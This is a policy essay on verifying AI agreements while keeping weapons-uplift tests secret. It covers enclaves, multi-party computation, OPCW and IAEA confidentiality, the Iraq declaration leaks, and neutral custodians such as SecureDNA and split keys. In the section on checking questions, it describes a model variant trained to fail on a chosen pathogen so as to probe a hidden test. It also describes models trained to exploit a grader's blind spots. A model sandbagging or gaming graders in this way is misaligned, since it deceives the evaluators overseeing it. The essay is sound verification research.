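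*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a physically guarded group of computers called a "trusted cluster". The state that wants to verify compliance would supply and operate the computers. The model's owner would control the building, block radio signals and other connections, supervise the operators and check that they left with nothing except the agreed result. Guards can take bribes, but states already accept that risk in their own data centers. Nobody had built such a cluster for this purpose when the proposal appeared in July 2025.

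Another approach requires neither side to trust a shared computer. In secure multi-party computation, each side keeps its secret on its own machines, and the machines exchange encrypted messages until they have calculated the result. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, tested this with Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Time per question | Data exchanged per question |
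|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | 0.05 seconds | Almost none, once the model and questions are loaded |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 39 gigabytes |

At that speed, 5,000 short questions would take about 17 hours, which two governments could easily tolerate. But GLM-5.1 has roughly a hundred times as many parameters, and a modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. The fastest versions of multi-party computation also assume that both sides follow the procedure honestly, and both sides have to know the model's architecture. The method therefore looks more promising for a short multiple-choice test than for a test in which an AI agent works for hours.

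### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A perfect enclave would prove only what ran inside it. A state could show that it is using the same model elsewhere by also running its everyday copies in enclaves and letting its rival compare the fingerprints. This would require far more secure hardware than a test, which needs only a few well-guarded machines. NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023 alone, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing that many would cost $120 billion.

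Fingerprints are also too strict, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a tamper-proof record showing that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But the two states would have to agree on what "slightly" means, and a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

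If the state never releases the model, the rival cannot query it directly and would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually help. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way for a developer to commit to one saved version of a model and prove certain claims about it without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) offers proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, but it measures performance only on small components and projects it only to models up to the size of GPT-2. The model's operator can still read the question, so the method would not keep a test secret. Neither kind of proof could rule out that the state has a more dangerous model it never declared.

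### Checking questions that nobody may read

A state that agrees to a hidden test has to worry about what is in it. If its rival wrote the questions, they might be designed to extract secrets, or to make any competent model seem dangerous by covering harmless textbook biology. If the state wrote the questions for its own model, the rival might suspect that they were too easy to reveal anything or too obscure for any model to answer.

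The fear that a test could extract a model's secrets is the easiest to address. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting the hidden test question the model but not read its weights, and reporting only a pass or fail. Reporting so little would also help the evaluator keep the test secret. If a dishonest developer could see exact scores, it could submit two versions of its model, one of them trained to fail whenever a question mentioned a certain pathogen. If that version got a lower score, the developer would know that the pathogen was in the test.

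Rajore and colleagues propose spot checks to judge the quality of the questions. The test's owner makes a cryptographic commitment to each question and answer. This hides them from the rival and prevents the owner from changing them. The rival then picks some questions at random, and the owner reveals them and their answers. If 5% of the questions are bad, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones are all good is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

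A sample of 100 questions would reveal half of a 200-question test. A sample of 20 would reveal only a tenth, but if 5% of the questions were bad, it would include none of the bad ones 36% of the time. It would still be enough to expose a very poor test, because if a fifth of the questions were bad, it would miss them all only about 1% of the time.

The owner could also show the rival a good test and then run a weak one. An enclave can prevent this by checking that the questions it receives are the ones in the locked boxes.

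The two sides can learn more about the test without revealing its questions. Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave can run any agreed check on the questions and release only the outcome. For instance, it could report how several public models score on the test, or count how many of the questions already appear in public benchmarks. But no automatic check could show the rival whether the questions cover the obstacles that matter most to an attacker.

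Rivals would find it harder to agree on elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's full ability, than on the test questions. An evaluator may want to fine-tune the model, give it tools and change the approach after seeing early results, and each change could require both sides to approve new code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that rivals could jointly build an AI evaluator to do this work, if they could make one that both trusted. It also warns that it may be impossible to prove that a test drew out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

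### Grading written answers and human trials

Code inside the enclave can grade multiple-choice answers, but written answers need a judge. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and graded them by hand. This did Google little harm because the public could already use the model. If Chinese evaluators did the same with an unreleased American model whose safeguards were off, they would learn its best answers to their weapons questions.

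An AI model could grade the answers inside the enclave instead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes experiments in which open-weight models processed private text in an enclave while a separate model monitored them. Two states could inspect an open-weight grader in advance and confirm by attestation that the enclave was using it. However, the owner of the tested model could use the same grader to train its model to write answers that the grader underrated. A small grader might also fail to recognize a good answer to a question that experts find difficult.

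Zero-knowledge proofs cannot solve this problem on their own. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that when a check depends on something outside the computer, such as a person's judgment or a laboratory experiment, no general method can verify it while keeping the underlying material secret. The paper's example is a company that wants to show a partner that its secret drug molecule works. The partner needs a sample to run its own experiment, but the sample would reveal the molecule's structure.

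Chiesa and colleagues also proved that secrecy becomes possible if the judge or laboratory digitally signs each result. A specialist could read a model's attack plans, grade them and sign the grades. The state could then prove to its rival that it had calculated the total correctly from signed grades, without revealing the plans. But the specialist would have to see everything, and both states would have to believe that the grades were honest. The states might look for such a specialist at a neutral custodian.

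A human trial suits an enclave even less, because the participants have to read the model's answers and act on them. Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory. An enclave could certify which model they used, and the laboratory could sign their results, but neither would show that the participants were really beginners or that the people with AI had tried as hard as those without it. The rival could send inspectors to watch, but the inspectors would see which tasks the state had chosen to test.

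## Confidentiality rules at the OPCW and the IAEA

When a test needs human inspectors, the state under inspection has to trust them with whatever they see. Two international inspectorates have dealt with this problem for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Both have confidentiality rules that an AI agreement could borrow.

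### The OPCW's rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows OPCW inspectors to request only the information they need to carry out their mandate. They must not record anything they come across that is unrelated to compliance. Plans and photographs needed for a single inspection can stay locked up at the plant. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

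Staff see confidential information only on a need-to-know basis. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to read that state's secrets. Staff must keep those secrets after they leave, although the individual agreements they sign expire five years after their employment ends.

In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels:

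| Level | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | Routine correspondence, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, customer lists |

The state that supplies information chooses its classification level, but may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The OPCW routinely gives members one another's declarations, whatever their classification, and each recipient must protect them at least as well as its own comparable secrets.

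If information leaks, the OPCW's director-general investigates and can punish staff. In serious cases the director-general can waive their legal immunity, so a national court can try them. A special commission considers disputes between a state and the organization. The OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff.

The hardest case for these rules is a "challenge inspection", in which one member demands a short-notice search of a site in another. The inspected state can then use "managed access", inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The convention's Verification Annex lets the state remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The state can also ask inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance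 another way.

The state that requested a challenge inspection may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and it is responsible for anything the observer leaks. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so states have tried managed access under these rules only in exercises.

### The IAEA's rules

During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, Japan and several European countries feared that inspectors would carry their industrial secrets to competitors. States with nuclear weapons would not have to accept the same inspections. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement therefore requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

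*INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises and have inspectors examine it there, instead of sending it to the agency.

Individual agreements repeat these duties. Article 5 of Iran's agreement with the IAEA forbids the agency from passing what it learns to any state, organization or person, with limited exceptions. One allows the agency to give specific information to its Board of Governors, which consists of 35 governments.

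The Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that many states have accepted, gives inspectors access to more places. It also requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against leaks. The IAEA's board approves this regime and periodically reviews it. A state can ask for limits on inspectors' access, called managed access, to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a weapon, but those limits must not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to confirm that the state has no undeclared nuclear material at the site.

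The IAEA publishes very little of what it learns. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and the IAEA finds no sign of violations, it may conclude in its yearly public statement that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For many other states, its conclusion covers only declared material. This resembles aggregate-only reporting, except that an international body has examined the underlying evidence.

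### The intelligence scandal in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, mostly with staff lent and paid by governments. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that American officials confirmed in January 1999 that the United States had collected intelligence through the commission.

The Iraqi forces that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for information about hidden weapons would also hear about his security. In 1996, UNSCOM's chairman approved a plan for inspectors to carry radio scanners, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. In 1998, the United States took over with automatic equipment that relayed the signals to the NSA. The US government said it gave UNSCOM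 everything relevant to the inspectors' work. It kept the rest, including material that might have helped it destabilize Saddam's government, and UNSCOM could not tell what had been withheld.

A second operation targeted Iraqi military communications rather than banned weapons. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, recounts a Washington Post report that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment to intercept them. UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about it. Secrecy agreements with the inspectors would not have prevented this, because the information was collected through the equipment, not leaked by the inspectors.

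UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, had stricter rules. Under the plan its chairman, Hans Blix, submitted to the United Nations (2000), most staff would be UN employees who could not take instructions from any government. Governments could give the inspectors intelligence but would receive none in return. The Security Council quickly approved the plan (Rice, 2000, *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*). Iraq did not let inspectors back until November 2002.

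### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

The Security Council had given Iraq 30 days to declare all its weapons programs. On 7 December 2002 Iraq handed over 11,807 pages, 352 pages of supplements and some computer disks. The declaration was supposed to prove that Iraq had disarmed, but it also described how Iraq had tried to build weapons. In a cover letter, Iraq's foreign minister warned that publishing the details would be dangerous.

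The Council had foreseen the problem, and its 15 members had agreed the day before that none of them would receive the document until UN experts had screened it. Blix promised to report the criteria for withholding anything, according to UN News' *To prevent proliferation, UN experts to review Iraqi Declaration before sharing it* (2002).

The agreement lasted two days. Preston (2002) reported in the New York Times that American officials did not want to wait seven to ten days for screening. Secretary of State Colin Powell called officials in Colombia, which held the Council's presidency that month and had just been promised more American military aid. Colombia then had the document released to the United States, which copied it for the other four permanent members.

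| Recipient | What it received | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Complete declaration | 8–9 December |
| Britain, China, France and Russia | Complete copies | 9–10 December |
| The ten elected members | About 3,500 edited pages | 17 December |

American officials argued that the permanent members had nothing to learn from the document because they already had nuclear weapons. The elected members had all promised not to acquire them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted their access to weapons information. One official also worried that the document would show what Iraq still lacked and that a friendly government might then supply it.

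This argument was much weaker for the chemical and biological sections. The Biological Weapons Convention does not recognize any state's right to have such weapons, so having nuclear weapons gave China or Russia no better claim to read those sections than elected members such as Norway or Ireland had.

UNMOVIC edited the chemical and biological material and the IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration* lists what the agency removed from the nuclear part:

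- information about weapons technology and how to turn nuclear material into a weapon
- descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop that technology or equipment for producing the material
- anything that could serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a guide to where to buy it

The second category covers failures as well as successes because information about failures can also be hazardous, as can a list of questions an AI model failed. The third category contains no scientific information.

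The IAEA said it had cut as little as possible, but the edited version was less than a third as long as the original. Many of the other 8,000 pages were probably left out because they were supporting material that nobody had time to edit, not because they were dangerous. UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration* (2002) reports that Blix described the main part of the declaration as about 3,000 pages and promised elected members a version of only that part.

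The editors were also protecting companies. *Arms suppliers to Iraq will be kept secret* (Lauria, 2002) reports that Blix said the editors would remove the names of Iraq's foreign suppliers. Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, told the Los Angeles Times that suppliers had helped UNSCOM on condition that it did not identify them publicly, and that the names could give other countries "a road map" to the technology (*Few to See Full Iraqi Report*).

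The names came out anyway. On 17 December, the day the elected members received their copies, the German newspaper Die Tageszeitung reported that it had seen the original. It said the document named 150 foreign companies, according to The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam*. Five governments, two inspectorates and Iraq had had access to the original, and it is unclear who gave it to the newspaper.

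Syria, an elected member, sent its copy back. It announced that it would not be a party to the Council's conclusions because it had not seen the whole declaration, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported on 19 December. Syria's objection was reasonable, because the Council had to judge whether Iraq was complying and two-thirds of its members could not read all the evidence. That day the IAEA told the Council that the nuclear section contained no substantive changes from Iraq's 1998 declaration. This conclusion was useful and revealed nothing about weapons, but the elected members had to take it on trust.

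Iraq might have had illicit access to inspectors' documents, according to the JIC's *An initial assessment of Iraq's WMD declaration* (2002), a British intelligence paper. The paper reports that Iraq's declaration included pages marked as restricted UNSCOM material.

The most worrying part of the episode for an AI agreement is how easily the screening plan collapsed. The inspectors had sensible criteria and edited thousands of pages in about ten days. But they worked for the Security Council, and Blix said he had "no problem" with the American plan. An inspectorate that holds a complete file may have to give it to its most powerful member states.

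### Iran's complaints about the IAEA

Iran accuses the IAEA of two kinds of leak, one of which is to the press. AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* quotes a confidential IAEA report that AFP saw in June 2026. On 13 November the IAEA sent its members another confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press described its contents the same day in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Two days later an Iranian spokesman called such leaks an intentional flaw in the agency's management and blamed American and European pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

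Leaks to the press happen, but the IAEA's own staff may not be responsible for them, because any government that receives a report can pass it to a journalist.

The other, far more serious accusation came in early November, when the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was passing information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports no evidence for the claim and notes that the agency did not immediately respond. The United States and Israel have repeatedly bombed Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025, so Iran has reason to fear that an inspector's notes could help them choose targets.

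The United States has added to that fear by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. On 10 November Iran's foreign minister asked Grossi to protect information gathered in inspections and raise the matter with the agency's board, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites and says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks.

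The IAEA cannot easily clear itself of an accusation of leaking, because nobody can prove that a leak did not happen. Such accusations also give a state with something to hide a respectable reason to keep inspectors out.

### A confidentiality annex for AI tests

An annex for weapons-uplift tests could borrow many of these rules. It might contain nine clauses:

1. **Scope.** Inspectors may request only what they need to judge whether a model exceeds the agreed limit on uplift. The parties list those records in advance. The list includes scores, test conditions and the hours spent on elicitation, but not threat models.
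2. **Classification.** The owner of a record chooses its level, as at the OPCW, but answer keys, graded outputs and elicitation techniques always belong in the top level. The owner must also classify each collection as a whole, since harmless records can be dangerous together.
3. **Storage.** Top-level records never leave the owner's premises. Inspectors read them there, on computers with no outside connection, and take away no notes. This extends the IAEA's rule on design information. It also prevents a repeat of 2002, because the inspectorate has no file to surrender.
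4. **Managed access.** The owner may hide model weights, training code and users' conversations. Inspectors choose sample questions at random, up to a fixed total for each test. Without that limit, inspectors who saw 20 new questions a year would have read a 200-question test within ten years. An owner that refuses a request must offer another way to settle the point, such as repeating part of the test in front of the inspectors.
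5. **Staff.** The inspectorate employs its own inspectors and gives the owner 30 days' notice of each one. They promise secrecy for life. For five years after leaving, they may not help to develop AI models, because they could use an elicitation technique without ever disclosing it.
6. **Equipment and intelligence.** Both states examine all equipment before an inspection. Governments may give the inspectorate tips but receive no intelligence in return.
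7. **AI systems.** Nobody may enter test material into an AI system that the owner has not approved, or use it to train one. The older agreements have no such rule.
8. **Reports.** All parties receive the same report at the same time, in a format they have agreed beforehand. If inspectors remove anything, they state what kind of information it was. They write every report on the assumption that a newspaper will obtain it.
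9. **Breaches.** Anyone who suspects a leak must tell the owner within a day. A joint commission hears disputes. The owner may suspend access to top-level records during an investigation, but must keep reporting verdicts, so that it cannot use an alleged leak to escape the agreement.

The eighth clause would be the hardest to enforce. A leaked report that an unreleased model gave serious help with a weapon would create an attention hazard, so the parties might want to omit the model's name from the written version and give it to each government in person.

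### Where the model breaks

The OPCW mostly protects the secrets of companies and armed forces. If a competitor learns how a plant makes its pesticide, the plant's owner suffers most of the damage. The OPCW can therefore release any information if the state concerned consents. Consent would not be enough for an AI test, because a leaked answer key could help someone attack a country that had no part in the agreement.

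The difference is one of degree, since the IAEA also handles information that could help someone build a bomb. But for most states, the agency's routine work is accounting for nuclear material, and someone who read those accounts would still need the material to make a weapon. Iraq's declaration was unusual in containing so much weapons knowledge, whereas a serious weapons-uplift test always contains some.

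Punishment is also less useful when the damage is permanent. Syria could return paper documents, but nobody can recall a file that someone has copied. The owner can retire leaked questions to keep the next test fair, but the old answers remain just as dangerous. Inspectors also remember what they read. A chemist who has read a question and its answer has all the information in them, whereas touring a plant does not give a chemist the plant itself.

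The number of readers therefore matters more than the penalties. Suppose each person who has read the test has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any year (an invented figure). Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with five readers and 87% with 40. Need-to-know rules keep the number small, but some inspectors have to read the questions for the rival to have any confidence in the test.

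The OPCW and the IAEA can recruit from well over a hundred countries, and they share information with all of those governments. Confidentiality would be harder in an agreement between only the United States and China, because anything the inspectorate shared with its members would go to the rival. The inspectorate would also have to hire its inspectors from the two rivals or find outsiders whom both trusted.

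## Neutral custodians for test material

If neither rival will let the other keep its tests, a third party might keep them for both. Both governments would need to trust this custodian. No such custodian is publicly known for AI weapons-uplift tests, but there are precedents in smallpox research, DNA screening and nuclear smuggling investigations.

### Four separate tasks

A custodian could do up to four jobs, which require different levels of access:

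| Task | What the custodian does | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Keeps the tests safe between uses | Nothing, if the owner encrypts them first |
| Running | Puts the questions to the model | The questions and the model, unless a secure enclave hides them |
| Grading | Judges the model's answers | The questions, the rubric and the answers |
| Attesting | Vouches for the result to both states | Evidence that everyone followed the agreed steps |

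Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary private benchmark requires the public to trust one organizer to check the problems, run the test, verify the answers and report the scores. Rival states could give these jobs to different bodies. A corrupt grader could leak a great deal of weapons knowledge, while a corrupt attester could mislead both states but would have few secrets to leak.

*Towards AI Safety Infrastructure* proposes an attestation system modeled on the certificates used to authenticate websites. Auditors would sign tamper-evident statements that other auditors could build on. For example, if one auditor certified that a model had scored below the agreed limit and another certified that the test was hard enough, a third could certify, without seeing the questions, that the model complied.

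### The case for an escrow service

In an online discussion of Bricman's hashed answer keys, someone who writes sensitive tests objected that the questions are too dangerous to share even without answers. They said some would be unsafe to ask even when mixed with any plausible number of decoys.

The test author suggested a service like escrow, in which a third party holds money until a buyer and a seller have both done their part. The evaluator would send its questions and the developer would send a copy of its model to an organization with a highly secure computer cluster. The organization would run the test, report the result and prove that it had deleted everything.

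However, moving a huge model to someone else's computers is difficult, and few developers would want to try. The participants also discussed sending an international official to set up the test in the developer's own data center and make sure the questions and logs were deleted afterward. Proving deletion is hard in either place, because erasing one copy doesn't show that no others exist.

### The two smallpox repositories

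Only two laboratories have international permission to keep the smallpox virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other, VECTOR, near Novosibirsk in Russia. A 2007 resolution requires the World Health Organization (WHO) to inspect both every two years and publish its reports after removing sensitive details, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*.

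Each government, rather than the WHO, stores and guards its own stock of the virus, and outside experts check how well it does so. WHO (2018) describes a five-day inspection in Atlanta in May 2017. Two representatives of the Russian laboratory came as observers but did not attend the inspectors' private discussions or hear their results. Only two inspectors could enter the long-term store. The Atlanta laboratory had closed for maintenance, so the team watched old security footage of a transfer instead of seeing staff handle the virus. The CDC remained responsible for the virus, and the WHO accepted no liability.

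The inspections have continued despite very bad relations between the countries involved. WHO teams visited VECTOR in October 2023 and November 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States formally left the WHO in January 2026 (Shaw 2026, Pandora Report). Three months later, WHO inspectors visited Atlanta as usual and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO 2026). The timetable has been less reliable, since more than four years passed between the VECTOR inspections of 2019 and 2023.

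Inspectors can check only the stocks they know about. *Smallpox Vials Discovered in Lab Storage Room, CDC Says* describes how American officials found forgotten vials of the virus outside the known stocks in 2014. An inspector of AI tests could just as easily miss a copy of the test material on an employee's laptop.

Custodians may also share an interest that other countries oppose. In 1996 the WHO's members decided to destroy the smallpox virus in June 1999, according to WHO, but both laboratories still have it. Dawn reported from one stormy meeting that the United States and Russia wanted to keep the virus for research while other governments wanted it destroyed. Two AI powers might likewise keep old test questions that the rest of the world would prefer them to destroy.

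The United States and China could copy this arrangement by keeping their tests at home and letting outsiders inspect the locks, access records and staff. That would make leaks less likely, but it would not show either state whether the other's tests were any good. This problem does not arise with smallpox, because nobody relies on the stored virus as evidence that a state is keeping a promise.

### SecureDNA's hidden list

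Companies that make synthetic DNA need to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Publishing the list could help attackers, and customers do not want to reveal their orders. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, present a free system, SecureDNA, that keeps both secret:

1. The DNA maker's computer divides an order into short fragments and disguises each one with a random number.
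2. Several "keyservers" each apply their share of a secret key to the disguised fragments, which they cannot read.
3. The maker's computer combines the results and removes the random number. This leaves a code for each fragment.
4. A database that stores the dangerous sequences only as codes reports whether any of them match.

An attacker trying to discover the list by guessing would have to send the keyservers a request for every guess, and the keyservers limit the number of requests. Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million DNA letters from orders in the United States, Europe and China.

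Scientists from rival states built SecureDNA together. Baum's co-authors work at institutions including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tsinghua University and the China National GeneBank. A Swiss foundation runs the system, and the project accepted no government money, to stay neutral.

But users still have to trust the foundation. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* that the foundation generates the secret key and issues the certificates on which all the others depend. They also describe a curator who knows the full list, although Baum and colleagues write that, by design, nobody does.

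Sherman and colleagues also found that the servers could not reliably verify who was contacting them. A corrupt keyserver could therefore pose as a DNA maker and use that maker's quota of requests to discover parts of the list. They considered the risk low, and a later version of the software fixed the flaw. SecureDNA's team replied that it relied mainly on monitoring for suspicious activity, and that secrecy mattered less because most of the hazards were already public. Neither point would reassure a state with a private weapons test, because the test questions are not public and the state would want to inspect the monitoring software, which SecureDNA has not released.

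SecureDNA's method could make Bricman's hashed answer keys much safer. A well-equipped state could check ten million guesses against an ordinary hashed key in 100 minutes, but would need 27 years if keyservers allowed only 1,000 guesses a day. Hashed keys would still have their other weaknesses, because SecureDNA's method also needs exact matches and leaves the questions readable.

### Split-key custody

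SecureDNA divides its key so that no single server can use it. A custodian could protect a store of encrypted tests in a similar way. The United States, China and the custodian would each hold a share of the key, and any two of them could open the store.

A simple version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 42. The system picks a random number, say 7, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 7*x*. The three shares are the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 49, 56 and 63. Someone with the first and third shares can see that the line rises by 14 in two steps, or 7 per step, so its height at *x* = 0 must be 42. One share isn't enough to work this out, because it doesn't show how steep the line is. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

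The table compares three rules using invented figures. Each holder has a 5% chance of letting a thief get its share, and a separate 5% chance of losing the share or refusing to use it.

| Who must agree | Chance that a thief can open the store | Chance that the parties cannot open it |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder of the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

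The two-of-three rule does well on both measures, but it lets China and the custodian open an American test without American consent. The United States could demand that its own share always be one of the two, but it could then block a test that its newest model was likely to fail.

Splitting the key among three parties protects only the stored copy of the test. The specialists who wrote the questions still know them, and the owner may have kept another copy. Once two key holders open the store, anyone who can read the test can also copy it. Whoever created the key could have kept a copy of it, unless the three parties generated it together.

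SecureDNA avoids one of these dangers because its servers never reassemble the key. They also regularly replace their shares of the key, so a thief has to steal enough shares to rebuild it between two replacements. Running an entire AI test without opening it would require secure multi-party computation, which is still far too slow for the largest models.

### Switzerland and the bomb plans

Switzerland's experience with nuclear weapons designs shows how hard it can be for a neutral state to act as custodian. In 2004 Swiss investigators collected files from the Tinners, a family of engineers they suspected of working for the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear official A. Q. Khan. The files included a design for an advanced nuclear weapon.

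The Swiss government decided in November 2007 to destroy the files under IAEA supervision, although prosecutors needed them as evidence. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that President Pascal Couchepin said this would keep the files from terrorists. A diplomat scoffed that a country that protects so many secret bank accounts "can guard a few CDs". Swissinfo's *Ministers refuse to release nuclear-bomb file* reports that the IAEA also considered Switzerland capable of storing such material safely.

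The obstacles were legal and political. Couchepin later said Switzerland had no right to keep the plans, according to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*. The German broadcaster DW reported that the IAEA had apparently told the Swiss they could transfer the files to one of the five recognized nuclear powers. The United States had urged Switzerland to destroy the files, mainly to hide the Tinners' links with the CIA, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008).

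Even the destruction was incomplete, because in late 2008 prosecutors found copies in their own archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. Officials replaced the sensitive passages with filler text so that the case could continue, then destroyed the copies after the final judgments, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

A neutral state without nuclear weapons would probably face the same legal problem if it held the material for a serious test of nuclear uplift. When investigators found an older bomb design in Libya, they put it under IAEA seal and sent it to Washington, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008). A custodian in a country such as Switzerland or Singapore is more plausible for biological and cyber tests.

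### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Trusted by both sides | Technically able | Secure against theft | Subject to whose law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organization | Possibly, if both are members | Would have to recruit AI and weapons specialists | Staff and members from many countries increase the risk | Its founding treaty, with immunity for most staff |
| Neutral state's institute, such as Singapore's | Probably more than either rival's own institute | Has run a double-blind test, but its knowledge of weapons is unclear | Would face two powerful intelligence services | The neutral state's |
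| Nonprofit, such as SecureBio | Unlikely if it is based in either rival state | Strong in biology, weaker on nuclear secrets | Probably has the smallest security budget | Its home country's |
| Joint body of the rivals | Each side trusts its own staff and watches the other's | Has access to both sides' experts | Every test has readers from the rival state | Both rivals' |

An international organization has to plan for its own closure. When the UN Security Council ended UNMOVIC, the inspectorate for Iraq, in 2007, a spokesperson told Arms Control Today that most of its documents were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive weapons information. The UN then had to decide how to organize the archive and how much of it to open. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring the custodian to return or destroy each test by a fixed date.

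SecureBio has the relevant skills, but its customers make it less neutral. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions licensing tests to several leading AI developers, a contract with CAISI and work for the European Union's AI Office. A nonprofit can also treat its users unfairly. Critics accuse GISAID, which runs a large database of virus sequences, of opaque governance and capriciously blocking some users, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*. A custodian that locked out one rival could wreck an agreement, so both states would need a way to appeal its decisions.

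Any single store would attract spies, especially if it held both states' tests, because each rival would have a reason to break in. A terrorist group would also need to break into only one site. The obvious remedy is to leave the tests where they are and give the custodian only a key share and the job of attesting. The custodian would then have no readable test to hand over, which also limits the damage if a powerful government pressures it, as the United States did Switzerland.

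Graders are harder to find. Few people outside the nuclear powers have designed a nuclear weapon, and the people who know most about the two rivals' secret tests work for the rivals. Graders for biology tests are easier to find because many countries have expert virologists, though these virologists may know little about weapons.

Graders from both rivals could work together. In the 1990s, American nuclear scientists worked with Chinese colleagues on protecting nuclear material, as they did with Russians. The American and Chinese scientists discussed general techniques instead of weapon designs. But their exchanges ended in 1999, amid accusations in Congress of Chinese nuclear espionage. Graders would also have to discuss the kind of detail that those scientists avoided.

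Dividing the tasks may therefore be the most workable arrangement. Each state would store its own tests under outside inspection, a small joint team would grade the answers, and a neutral institute would hold a key share and sign the results. The institute would need few weapons experts and would have little worth stealing. The joint team would still expose some questions to the rival, so the states would have to decide how much of each test the team could see.

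### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

American and Chinese testers are already preparing to cooperate on a less sensitive problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Beijing-based Concordia AI have launched a working group on how to test AI models' biological abilities, with technical advice from SecureBio. Its members will come from organizations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that design or run such tests.

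The group will compare published methods and try to agree on shared terms and the minimum information every report should include. It will also examine when testers can fairly compare two results, and how far a high test score is evidence of real biological risk. NTI warns that without consistent reporting, people may attribute a difference between two results to the models when the tests caused it.

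The group plans to publish its findings on methods, along with voluntary reporting rules and research priorities. The announced plans do not include exchanging private questions or unpublished scores, running joint tests or storing anyone's material. Leaving these out keeps the information hazard low and probably makes it easier for Chinese and American organizations to take part.

A common reporting standard would still help a custodian, which cannot vouch for a result until both states agree on what the result must include. The meetings could also help each side find specialists it might later accept as graders. But the rules will be voluntary, and the group will not be able to check whether governments follow them in secret tests.
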